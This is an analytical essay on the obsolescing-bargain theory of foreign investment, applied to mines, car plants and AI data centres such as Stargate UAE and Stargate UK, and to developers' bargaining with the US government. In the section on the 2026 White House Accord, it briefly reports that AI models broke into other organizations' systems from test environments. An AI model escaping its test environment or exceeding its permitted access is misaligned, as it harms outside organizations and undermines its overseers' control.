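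The Chilean case therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one, that Kennecott's alliances helped it recover a debt from a hostile government but did not stop that government from taking the mine. The alliances may have been better suited to a less hostile government. Moran reports that when Kennecott made its arrangements, many in Santiago expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, on whom a little foreign pressure might have worked.

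The case gives more support to Vernon's own mechanism. Chile reopened its deals with companies that could not move their mines, when it could run the mines without them. Production in 1971 was 13% higher than in the companies' best year, although it was well below what the companies had planned and costs rose.

The quarrel over profits also has something circular about it. A company that fears expropriation needs a higher return to invest at all. Let *r* be its return in a safe country, *p* the chance each year that the host seizes the investment, and *b* the fraction of its value that the company would get back. Edwards shows that a company that cares only about average returns then needs:

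required return = [*r* + *p*(1 − *b*)] / [1 − *p*(1 − *b*)]

If Kennecott earns 11.6% worldwide, an investment with a 10% chance of seizure, after which the company would recover half the value, must return about 17.5% to match that. Edwards prints 22%, but his formula gives the lower figure. A government that confiscates everything above 12% as excessive is therefore taking part of the premium that investors demanded for the risk of seizure.

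Risk cannot easily justify all of Kennecott's profits, though. Edwards estimates that they averaged 32% a year in Chile. Risk would justify profits that high only if the company had faced a 16% chance every year of losing everything.

### Why factories are harder to hold hostage

A government that seizes a copper mine gets a standard metal it can sell to anyone, while one that seizes a car plant gets the machines for this year's model but no designs for the next one.

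Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*, studied the conflict over the creation of Mexico's car industry between 1960 and 1964 and found nearly the reverse of Vernon's pattern. Mexico was strongest at the start, because foreign car makers wanted to sell to Mexicans and the government could shut out any company that refused to manufacture there on its terms. The companies' power grew after they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers, because driving one of them out would have hurt many Mexican businesses, and Mexico still wanted their new technology.

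Brazil had used the same advantage a few years earlier. *Determinants of Firm Entry into the Brazilian Automobile Manufacturing Industry, 1956–1968*, an archival study, concludes that the companies entered partly because the government's policies made its deadlines and its threat to close the market credible. In both countries, the host's main asset was permission to sell, which it could withhold most easily before a company had arrived.

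Mexico could still change the rules for car companies fifteen years after they arrived, but it had less control over how they responded. In 1969 the government began requiring the companies to offset the parts they imported with exports. Disappointed with the results, it raised the export requirements significantly in June 1977, as Bennett and Sharpe describe in *Transnational Corporations, Export-Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade*. In *Transnational Corporations And The Political Economy Of Export Promotion* (1979), they point out that much of the trade took place inside the companies, where demand responded little to Mexican policy, and that the government struggled to punish companies that resisted.

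One industry in one country might be an exception, so *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) uses data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin surveyed large companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, and left out mining and oil. Many host governments wanted local investors to own part of each subsidiary, so he measured a company's bargaining success by the share it kept. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, he used Tobit regression, a statistical method designed for outcomes that run into a limit.

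Bargaining power helped explain who owned what, as Vernon's approach implies, but Kobrin found no inherent tendency for manufacturing deals to erode as mining and oil deals had. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the industry had little global integration, meaning its plants depended little on plants in other countries. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the bargain eroded very slowly, and the company's power could even increase.

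Both conditions worsen the host's outside option. A company whose technology keeps changing can withhold the next version. If the government seizes a plant that makes gearboxes for the company's factories abroad, the plant loses its customer. Vernon had partly anticipated this, since he thought companies regained their early advantage when an industry's technology grew more demanding. Kobrin's example is oil, where companies recovered some power as drilling moved into deep and difficult water.

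Ownership is a rough measure of who won, as Kobrin knew. A 60% stake is a poor result for a company that wanted 100% when the host wanted it to have 50%, but a good one for a company that wanted 66% when the host wanted it to have 40%. A company can also get the ownership it wants by conceding something else. IBM won full ownership of a computer plant in Mexico in 1985 by promising much more investment and large exports. Kobrin's study is also hard to use as a test of a theory about time, because he compared different subsidiaries instead of following the same ones for decades. He had to infer how bargains change from the differences between them.

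Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed foreign companies in India over time and found that the bargain could erode in manufacturing too. A 1973 law required most foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian subsidiaries to 40%, with exceptions for those that brought advanced technology or exported heavily. In the fifteen years after the restrictions took effect, foreign ownership fell, as Vernon's theory suggests. Coca-Cola and IBM left the country instead of giving up control.

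Vachani tested nine possible influences on two kinds of success. Static success is the share of ownership a company has at a given time, and dynamic success is how much of its original ownership it keeps. Some influences that earlier studies had linked to static success mattered less for dynamic success or had a different effect. American companies kept less of their ownership than British and other European ones. Eden and colleagues report that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept more of theirs.

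The result on technology agrees with Kobrin's. He would also have expected power to shift to the host in India, because its protected market left most foreign subsidiaries selling to Indians and cut off from global production. The result on size is harder to reconcile with Vernon's argument, because if sunk investment makes a company a hostage, a bigger investor should have to give up more. Perhaps the Indian government needed the large investors too much to press them as hard.

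Still, India's case shows that factories are not necessarily safe. The government changed the terms for the whole economy with one law, without waiting for each company's bargaining position to weaken.

### The political bargaining model

By the early 2000s, many business scholars thought the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful theory. Companies had become good at protecting their deals. In the 1980s, oil companies in Canada defeated a hostile national energy programme by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment. Chile's government had once forced foreign oil companies to let a local company, COPEC, into their cartel. Bucheli found in *Multinational Corporations, Business Groups, and Economic Nationalism* that COPEC later protected them because it had ties to the country's powerful business groups.

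Governments had also become more open to foreign investment. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced* (Wint, 2005) cites United Nations figures showing that 95% of changes in national investment policy between 1991 and 2002 favoured investors. Few governments still screened foreign companies before letting them in.

Eden, Lenway and Schuler replied that the theory should be broadened. Vernon's model starts with a company's entry and predicts that its position will decline. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, such as tariffs and technical rules, and power can shift either way. They consider Vernon's pattern a useful but rare special case. They keep his three ingredients (goals, resources and constraints) but change what each includes.

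Vernon assumed that the two sides' goals conflict, even though both gain from a deal. In the newer model, the goals differ and may either clash or overlap. They overlap, for example, when a government wants an industry that can compete abroad and the company wants skilled workers and good infrastructure. Companies also want legitimacy, meaning the host treats them as it would a domestic firm. A newcomer usually lacks this and may have to earn it through local partnerships and years of good behaviour.

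A company's resources include patents and other property, know-how that outsiders find hard to copy, and relationships. For a frontier AI developer, these might be its model weights, its researchers' experience of training large models, and its contacts in ministries. The host country offers things that cannot move, such as its market, location and minerals. A resource gives its holder bargaining power to the extent that the other side wants it and cannot find it elsewhere. A country's universities, for example, give it no bargaining power over a company that only wants cheap electricity.

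Constraints prevent a party from using all the power its resources would give it. A government may be weak at home, short of foreign currency or bound by a trade treaty. A company may have made promises to its home government or to another host. Eden and colleagues emphasize earlier contracts, because a government that has promised one company special treatment may be unable to offer the same to a rival. In repeated bargaining, unlike a series of separate deals, each agreement limits what the parties can offer in the next.

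The outcome should favour the side with more power after allowing for the constraints. The winner is the side whose goals are closest to the final policy, though both sides can win.

### Does the wider model predict anything?

One objection to that last step is that if an analyst can tell who had more power only by looking at who won, the claim that the more powerful side wins can never be wrong. Having many ingredients makes this worse, because the analyst can credit a company's rare technology when it does well and blame its lack of legitimacy or some earlier contract when it does badly. Vernon's model was wrong about many factories, but evidence could at least contradict it.

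The best reply is that researchers can derive narrower claims from the model and test them. Eden and Molot (2002) had already done this with an earlier version of the model in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*. They derived five propositions about what happens when a second group of foreign companies enters an industry and compared them with nine policy outcomes in the Canadian car industry over about a century.

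The insiders were Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, which had dominated the industry since the 1920s. The Auto Pact, a 1965 agreement between Canada and the United States, let them import cars and parts into Canada duty-free as long as they kept up production there. Honda, Toyota and Hyundai opened Canadian plants in the 1980s and became the outsiders. Eden and Molot's third proposition was that later bargains would favour the insiders until the outsiders had gained equal legitimacy.

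Several outcomes fitted the theory. The free trade agreement between Canada and the United States in the late 1980s closed the Auto Pact to nearly all newcomers. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 then raised the share of a car that companies had to make in North America to avoid duty, from 50% to 62.5%. This hurt the Asian companies, which imported more of their parts.

In two cases, the outcome was the opposite. When American customs officials tried to charge duty on Honda Civics built in Canada, the Canadian government sided with Honda. It also cut the tariff on most imported parts from 9.2% to 2.5% in 1993 and abolished it two years later, over the objections of the American companies.

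These failures count in the model's favour because they show that a proposition drawn from it can be wrong. Eden and Molot's explanation for them is less convincing. They argue that the Honda dispute was a turning point, after which Canada saw the Asian companies as insiders. But in 1998 Canada decided to keep a tariff on imported cars, which the Asian companies paid and the American ones did not. When the World Trade Organization ruled against this arrangement, Canada scrapped the Auto Pact and made all the companies pay the tariff, which protected the American companies' Canadian production from cheaper imports. Eden and Molot count these decisions as support for their third proposition, but it would no longer have applied to the Asian companies if they had already become insiders.

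Their fourth proposition does better. It holds that a home government can shift the outcome towards its own companies, depending on how much the host needs that government. American pressure helped the insiders throughout. Japan had less influence over Canada. It and the European Union took the tariff dispute to the World Trade Organization and won, but Canada's response still favoured the American companies. An analyst could have ranked the two home governments beforehand by their share of Canada's trade, whereas no one could have made such a ranking using "legitimacy".

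The political bargaining model is mostly descriptive, and its predictions come from assumptions that the researcher adds. Supply and demand theory similarly cannot predict the price of wheat without information about the harvest. Relying on added assumptions is legitimate, provided that the researcher measures each side's alternatives and commitments before the outcome and does not revise those measurements afterwards.

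Vernon's special case has kept some predictive power. He warned in 1998 that the good relations between governments and firms in the 1990s would not last. Oil and gas prices then rose, and governments reopened deals in the industries where his mechanism should be strongest. Bolivia took control of its gas industry in 2006, and Venezuela took majority stakes in foreign oil projects in 2007. In 2012, Argentina seized 51% of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner.

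Kobrin's two conditions, changing technology and global integration, are probably the most useful addition to Vernon's theory, because an analyst can check them before a dispute starts. They do not settle every case. A data centre, for example, stays on its site for decades, which favours the host government, but it needs new chips every few years, which favours the company.

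## Bargains with countries that host data centres and buy AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) applies Vernon's theory to AI data centres. Once a company has built one, the host government can raise a tax rate it had promised to keep low, renegotiate access to land or electricity, or require the company to keep data in the country. Companies that expect this ask for higher returns, commit for shorter periods or stay away. In the World Bank's view, they fear sudden rule changes more than strict regulation, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated countries.

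This argument treats a data centre as a single asset, like a mine. But an AI company working abroad relies on buildings, electricity, chips and model weights, and often on machines outside the host country. The host government has different leverage over each.

### What a host can hold hostage

Buildings and power supply are the parts of a data centre most like Vernon's mine. A substation can't be moved and lasts for decades, so the firm's bargaining position on this part of the investment should weaken once it is built. The host government also has more leverage than the cost of the building suggests. Most of the money goes into chips, which earn nothing without electricity, so a government that can switch off the power can cut off the revenue from everything inside.

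A host country can also charge more for power without driving the company away. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, electricity costs an American data centre less than 5% of its annual revenue, so the owner could absorb a steep rise. Some American governors have already turned to new taxes on data centres' energy use, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Residents complain that the centres create few jobs and may raise local power prices, much as the voters Vernon described complained about departing profits. The strain could be greater in a small country. A campus planned in the United Arab Emirates could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

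The chips in a data centre give the host government leverage over the company, but only for a few years. Operators replace chips every three to six years, so a data centre with a twelve-year life needs two to four sets. A government that seized a new set could use it for a while, but the chip designer or its home government could refuse to supply the next one. The host's leverage is therefore greatest just after delivery. By the time the chips are due for replacement, the company has recovered much of its original bargaining position, because it can install the new ones in another country.

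The bargain over chips should hold as long as the host wants future chips. A government that expects export controls to cut it off anyway has less reason to refrain from seizing the ones already there. Some chips are also easier to take than others. Brookings notes that smugglers can carry Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Cerebras's much larger WSE-3 is harder to steal. In a dispute, a company might try to ship the portable chips home, but the host could stop them at the airport.

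Model weights differ from both because a host can copy them. The developer would still have its model, but the host could also run it or pass it to a rival state. No later settlement can undo the copying, so the host can use the threat of copying as leverage only until it carries it out. Brookings also warns that local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

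A developer that promises to run a model inside the country cannot avoid this risk entirely, because the machines there need the weights to answer users' questions. Encryption makes theft harder, but a government with access to the building has more opportunities than a distant hacker. Theft could suddenly end this part of the bargain. The developer's best protection is to keep its newest models elsewhere and let the local ones go out of date, so that a copy soon loses most of its value.

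When a company serves a model from another country, the host has nothing on its territory to seize. It can still block the service or fine the company, so its main bargaining asset is permission to sell, as it was for Mexico with the car makers. That permission is worth a lot in a large market. But the bargain should shift in the company's favour as hospitals and tax offices build their work around the model, because blocking it then does the host more harm, while the company can still withhold an update or cut off access.

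If a developer serves everyone from its home country, users far away get slower answers. Training is much less sensitive to location, so a developer could train its models at home and build abroad only what it needs to serve customers. This would limit what any host country could take.

### Changing one figure in the example

A company can use its control over the model to protect its data centre. In the earlier example, a project yielded 100 a year. Renegotiation left the company with 35, less than the 40 it could earn elsewhere, so it would not build without guarantees.

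Now suppose that the company can withhold model updates, and that the plant is worth much less to the host without them. The host's outside option falls from 30 to 10. If the two sides still split the surplus equally:

company receives: 0 + ½(100 − 0 − 10) = 45

host receives: 10 + ½(100 − 0 − 10) = 55

The company now gets more than 40, so it builds. The host also gains, getting 55 instead of the 30 it would have had if the company had stayed away. The host's promise not to squeeze the company is more believable because the host needs updates.

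The bargain still erodes, since the company gets less than the 55 it was originally given, but the loss is too small to stop the investment. This agrees with Kobrin's finding that changing technology protects foreign manufacturers. The result depends on the models continuing to improve. If next year's model were hardly better than this year's, withholding it would do the host little harm, and the host's outside option would rise back towards 30.

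A company's threat to cut off a country also has to be believable. Carrying it out would lose the company its revenue there and alarm its customers elsewhere, so it may prefer to accept worse terms.

### Ramamurti's two tiers

The example leaves out the company's home government. Ramamurti (2001) argued in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?* that the traditional model had become obsolete because bargaining between multinationals and developing countries now happened in two tiers. In the first, the home and host governments negotiate rules on foreign investment, directly or through international institutions. In the second, the company and the host negotiate a particular project within those rules, as in Vernon's model.

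A treaty might forbid the host to demand local ownership, or let an investor take the host to international arbitration. That takes some matters out of the second tier and makes it riskier for the host to reopen others. A government may lose one investor if it breaks a promise to a company, but it can also lose trade or military protection if the promise was to a powerful state. Ramamurti expected the extent of liberalization to vary predictably with the industry and the pair of countries involved.

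His first tier is mostly about how far a host opens up to foreign investors. In AI, bargaining also covers which exports the home state will allow. The UAE was already eager to have American data centres, but it needed Washington's permission to import the chips.

### What the governments settled in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the rules they agreed on. The UAE promised strict measures to keep chips and computing power from being diverted to unauthorised users, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities. They reserved the computing power for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies).

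The bargain covered more than the campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. In return, it got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. The American data centres belong to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

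These terms removed much of the leverage a host might otherwise have had over the companies later. If the Americans become difficult, the UAE cannot offer the campus to a Chinese developer without breaking its agreement with Washington. It also cannot freely decide who uses the campus's computing power.

The companies had to arrange the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that will cost about $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank also involved. Rents, construction schedules, the terms for ending a lease and the division of the cost are matters for their contracts. The division of the cost matters a great deal for the theory because, if OpenAI rents the computing, most of the sunk investment belongs to others. The UAE then has less leverage over OpenAI than Chile had over Anaconda, which owned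 its mines there.

The UAE's investment in American data centres gives Washington a hostage of its own, because that money is sunk in a country where Emirati law does not apply. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that such hostages can support a deal by making both sides' promises more believable. Here the exchange looks unequal, because the UAE also needs American approval for later generations of chips and would risk a great deal by putting pressure on OpenAI over the first generation.

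American officials still have a reason to be cautious about building much more abroad. Brookings warns that if large parts of the US AI industry came to depend on foreign data centres, the host states would gain leverage that is hard to undo. One campus is unlikely to create that dependence while almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But the hosts' leverage would grow with each additional campus, even if every deal favoured the Americans.

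### How much exists by late 2026

Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In late October, G42 still expected to meet that target but had given no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The first 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already running more than 200 megawatts in December 2025.

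The war between Iran and the United States has put the rest of the plan in doubt. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

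By September, Emirati officials were revising the design, according to six anonymous sources cited by Reuters. The first phase would probably continue with better protection against air attack, while the later phases would be spread around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how far the changes might affect costs or timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and this may well be true of the first phase.

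Iran falls outside both of Ramamurti's tiers. It can threaten the data centre to put pressure on the states that signed the agreements, even though it signed none itself, and no agreement between the UAE and the United States can guarantee the building's safety. Iran's threats also change what the UAE can offer. One estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times the price before the war.

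Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first among ten countries for returns on a data centre before accounting for the war. In their short-war scenario, with a six-month delay, its returns fall 1.7% below those in the United States. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and higher construction and insurance costs, they fall 7.8% below and the UAE drops to sixth place. These are rough guesses because good data on the war's effects is scarce, but they suggest the UAE may have to offer more for the later phases, such as air defences at its own expense.

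Building in stages gives the companies some protection against the host, though not against Iran. If the UAE reopened the deal after the first 200 megawatts, it would risk losing the other 4,800. That protection will weaken towards the end, when little is left to build.

### A pause in Britain

Stargate UAE is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments that want their own AI capacity. Britain's version went much less smoothly. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. But OpenAI said only that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, in early 2026, meaning that it would look into renting them. The number might rise to 31,000 over time.

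OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Little work was under way. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no current planning applications or construction for data centres at Cobalt Park, the only site the companies had named. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently announced the project without having visited a key site.

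OpenAI had the better bargaining position because it could leave and lose almost nothing. Its agreement with the government was non-binding, and it had no half-finished building in Britain that the government could use as leverage. It is less clear that OpenAI was using this position to bargain.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, suggested that OpenAI might have paused the project to press for clearer support. The government had planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but in late March, after protests from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position that denied developers open access to copyrighted works. OpenAI paused the project soon afterwards, which fits McCluggage's suggestion. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because developers face similar copyright problems elsewhere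 in Europe.

OpenAI's finances explain the pause better. Bloomberg linked it to the company's effort to limit spending before going public. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* adds that OpenAI was not planning to expand its main Stargate data centre in Texas either.

OpenAI also held back from a similar project at Narvik in northern Norway, where it had discussed renting capacity from Nscale but never reached an agreement. Six days after the British pause, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional Nvidia chips there, as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Northern Norway has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, so high energy prices cannot easily explain why OpenAI held back in both countries.

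Britain does have power problems, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a British project takes 34 months to get from approval to running chips, a year longer than in the UAE, and grid connections outside Scotland can take five years or more. In October 2026, Microsoft gave up plans to use an Nscale data centre in Britain because of concerns about the site's power supply. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

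If money was OpenAI's main problem, its leverage was of limited use, because a government has little reason to change its copyright law for a company that might stay away regardless. OpenAI could avoid a bad deal but was poorly placed to get a better one. The data-centre builder was more exposed than either OpenAI or the government. Nscale found another tenant in Norway, but a company that has built for one customer is in trouble if that customer leaves and nobody replaces it.

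OpenAI wanted access to the British market, which it counts among its five largest for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. Unlike Mexico with the car makers, Britain let OpenAI sell without building anything, so the company kept its British customers despite the pause. Making sales conditional on building would have been risky, because British businesses would have lost a service they already used if OpenAI had refused.

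### Sovereign AI and the oil concessions

Governments often sign such deals to become less dependent on foreigners, but critics argue that the deals make them more dependent. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models, and warns that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means.

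Sovereignty has several meanings, and a product may provide one kind without another. A data centre inside the country helps a government control what data crosses its border. It does much less to keep outsiders from exercising authority within the country if a foreign company still decides how the model behaves and when to update it. South Korea's government ran into this problem when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which the government considers Korean, as disputed between Korea and Japan. Running the same model in a Korean data centre would not have changed the answer, and the incident encouraged Korean efforts to build their own models.

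Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies obtained in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Those contracts gave a company exclusive rights over large areas of land, so it controlled much of what happened there even though the state was formally sovereign. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, a British-led boycott kept most of its oil off the world market until after the coup of 1953. A government that seized a data centre could likewise have the machines but no new models to run on them.

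The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came for a resource the host already had, while AI companies offer to bring one. Yew and colleagues reply that this contrast may hide what AI companies take away, including data. They recommend tracing data as a resource and measuring how much technology the host actually acquires.

The warning about dependence is in one respect stronger for AI than for oil. Oil left in the ground is still there once a state has trained its own engineers and found other buyers, as many producers had by the 1970s, so the oil states' bargaining position improved over time. A model that nobody updates falls further behind each year, so time may instead improve the AI supplier's position.

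The example can show how much dependence is too much. Suppose the host keeps adopting the company's AI after the plant opens and gradually abandons its older systems. Its outside option, or fallback, then gets worse, and it can become negative if losing the company would do more harm than the remaining assets are worth:

| Host's fallback after building | Company gets | Host gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
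| 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 |
| −10 | 55 | 45 |
| −40 | 70 | 30 |

In the top row, the company expects to get less than 40 and does not build, so the host never receives its 65. A fallback of 20 is best for the host because it is just low enough to persuade the company to build. At −10, both sides get what they first agreed. Below −10, the company has a reason to reopen the deal, and below −40, the host would have been better off not signing it. Some dependence therefore helps the host attract the investment, but more than is needed to attract it costs the host money.

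The UAE may be moving down this table. EconoTimes reports that in April 2026 the government set a goal of using agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Whether this weakens its bargaining position depends on how easily it could replace the models. An agency that uses AI for everything still has a good fallback if it can switch suppliers in a week, but one that has built its procedures around a single company's tools may need years to switch.

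Competition between suppliers is the best argument against the critics. An office can change its language model more easily than a country can switch oil companies after tying its refineries to one. A buyer can also download a weaker model and run it without the original developer's permission. But two American suppliers give less protection than they seem to if the US government can stop both from serving foreigners, as it stopped Anthropic for part of the summer of 2026.

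It rarely makes sense for a country to build everything at home. *AI's Political Impact*, the sixth chapter of the World Bank's report, concludes that "AI sovereignty" is expensive and does not always work, and that developing countries' access to AI infrastructure depends on geopolitics. The World Bank instead advises countries to avoid deepening their dependence on any single supplier. A host government could, for example, pay for a second model that it hardly uses and regularly test whether its tax office can run on that model. The first supplier would also learn from these tests how good the government's fallback is.

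## Bargaining with the home government as a partner

A host government may keep a second supplier ready in case a foreign company cuts it off. A home government has less need for one because its own developers have almost nowhere else to move. By Vernon's logic, the companies should therefore be in a very weak position. Yet in September 2026 President Trump promised the leading American AI companies that he would not hold them back. By then one of them, Anthropic, had spent half a year in court against his defence secretary.

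### Why home differs from a host country

A developer that dislikes Germany's terms can build in the Emirates instead. Leaving its home state is much harder because of its ties there, and the home government can obstruct the move. If that government treats model weights as a controlled export, the company can't take its main asset abroad without permission. The government can therefore influence the company's outside option as well as the deal itself.

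By Eden's account, Vernon's last book described European and Japanese multinationals as increasingly footloose and threatening to leave home unless they got more privileges. A frontier AI developer can plausibly threaten to build its next data centre abroad, but hardly to move the company itself. Trump has made the data-centre threat on the companies' behalf. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes his warning that if local opposition continued, data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations."

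The home government regulates what the company may release and to whom, buys its models, and protects them from foreign spies. Each role gives it leverage in the others. For example, a government that is dissatisfied as a customer can switch suppliers and also use its regulatory powers to try to stop others from buying the company's models.

The bargaining also has no end date. A mining concession runs for a fixed term, but a developer releases new models several times a year, and each one raises new questions about secrecy, safety and military use. Eden reads Vernon's question about what a company has done lately as the obsolescing bargain from the home country's point of view. In the year after his last book, Vernon complained that officials were slow to recognize such problems because so many arose in home countries instead of host countries.

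American officials now ask Vernon's question often. Trump said in September that the executives had agreed to win over opponents of data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal* quotes a White House fact sheet in which companies promise to pay for "all power delivery infrastructure upgrades" that their data centres need. It is unclear how much of the grid that covers.

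A company at home does have one advantage that Anaconda lacked in Chile. Although it cannot easily leave, it can lobby legislators, argue in public, and sue the government in courts that recognize its constitutional rights. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and this kind of complaint "voice".

### What partnership requires

A company can bargain with its home government as a partner only if each side holds something the other cannot soon replace, both gain from the deal, and the company can withstand the consequences of refusing. An army needs the company more once it has built the company's model into its classified systems.

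The cost of refusing depends on what the government can do to a company that says no, and what doing it would cost the government. Take the earlier figures for a deal worth 100, where the company could get 40 elsewhere and the government could get 30 without it. Suppose the government can threaten a penalty for refusal, and the two sides still split the surplus equally:

| Situation | Company's outside option | Government's outside option | Company gets | Government gets |
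| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Penalty would cost the company 30 and the government 10 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Penalty would cost each side 20 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Talks fail and the government imposes the 30/10 penalty | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

More generally, if the penalty would lower the company's payoff by *p* and the government's by *k*, the threat reduces what the company gets from a deal by (1 − *s*)*p* − *sk*. With an equal split, the threat helps the government only if carrying it out would hurt the company more than the government. If the government does carry it out, both end up with less than they would have had from either deal.

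The table also shows that a company can get good terms without being free to refuse them. If *m* is the least the company needs to stay in business, it can survive refusing as long as *c* − *p* is at least *m*. Suppose *m* were 20. The company in the second row would get 45 from the deal but would go out of business if it refused, so it would be the government's instrument despite being well paid.

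### Singh and Reuel's four kinds of influence

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to scholarship that treats states and AI companies as rivals for a fixed stock of power. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side's actions and autonomy. Either side can strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four combinations, and they list political, economic and technical mechanisms for each:

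| Who acts | Effect on the other side | Some of the mechanisms | Case study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Strengthens the company | Lighter rules, protection from antitrust law, priority for chips and energy | The United States in Trump's second term |
| State | Weakens the company | Fines, mandatory audits, export controls | The European Union's digital laws |
| Company | Strengthens the state | Surveillance, military tools, better public services | DeepSeek in China |
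| Company | Weakens the state | Threats to relocate, secrecy about models, lobbying | Meta and political interference |

The framework correctly allows for both sides to gain, which an account of companies and governments fighting for control would leave out. In the bargaining formula, both sides can gain because *V* can grow.

The case studies are less convincing. In the Meta case, the main actors were Russian operatives who used the company's platforms to influence American elections, and Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell whether such companies undermine states deliberately or merely carry other people's messages. Their American case relies on Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture. They describe it in one passage as an intended investment by the Department of Energy and in another as a partnership of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. The second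 description is much more accurate, because the money was meant to come mostly from investors. The case therefore shows a government encouraging companies more than funding them.

More seriously, the framework classifies an action by its effect and ignores why the company took it. DeepSeek counts as strengthening the Chinese state partly because it censors its models' answers, as Chinese rules require. A company that volunteered the same censorship in exchange for a contract would be classified the same way. The framework therefore can't distinguish a partner from an instrument, because that requires knowing what would have happened to the company if it had refused.

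Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power changes hands and that they leave out countermeasures. For instance, a government that gains from a company's surveillance tools may come to depend on them, which would later strengthen the company. The table works best as a checklist of effects to look for. Two American dealings from 2026 show what an analyst has to add.

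### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking other systems.
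2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The language about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

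These promises place little burden on the companies. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, which makes it less threatening than a report to a regulator would be.

In return, the developers mostly got restraint from the government. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord also serves in place of rules that Congress might otherwise have written. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,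 calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

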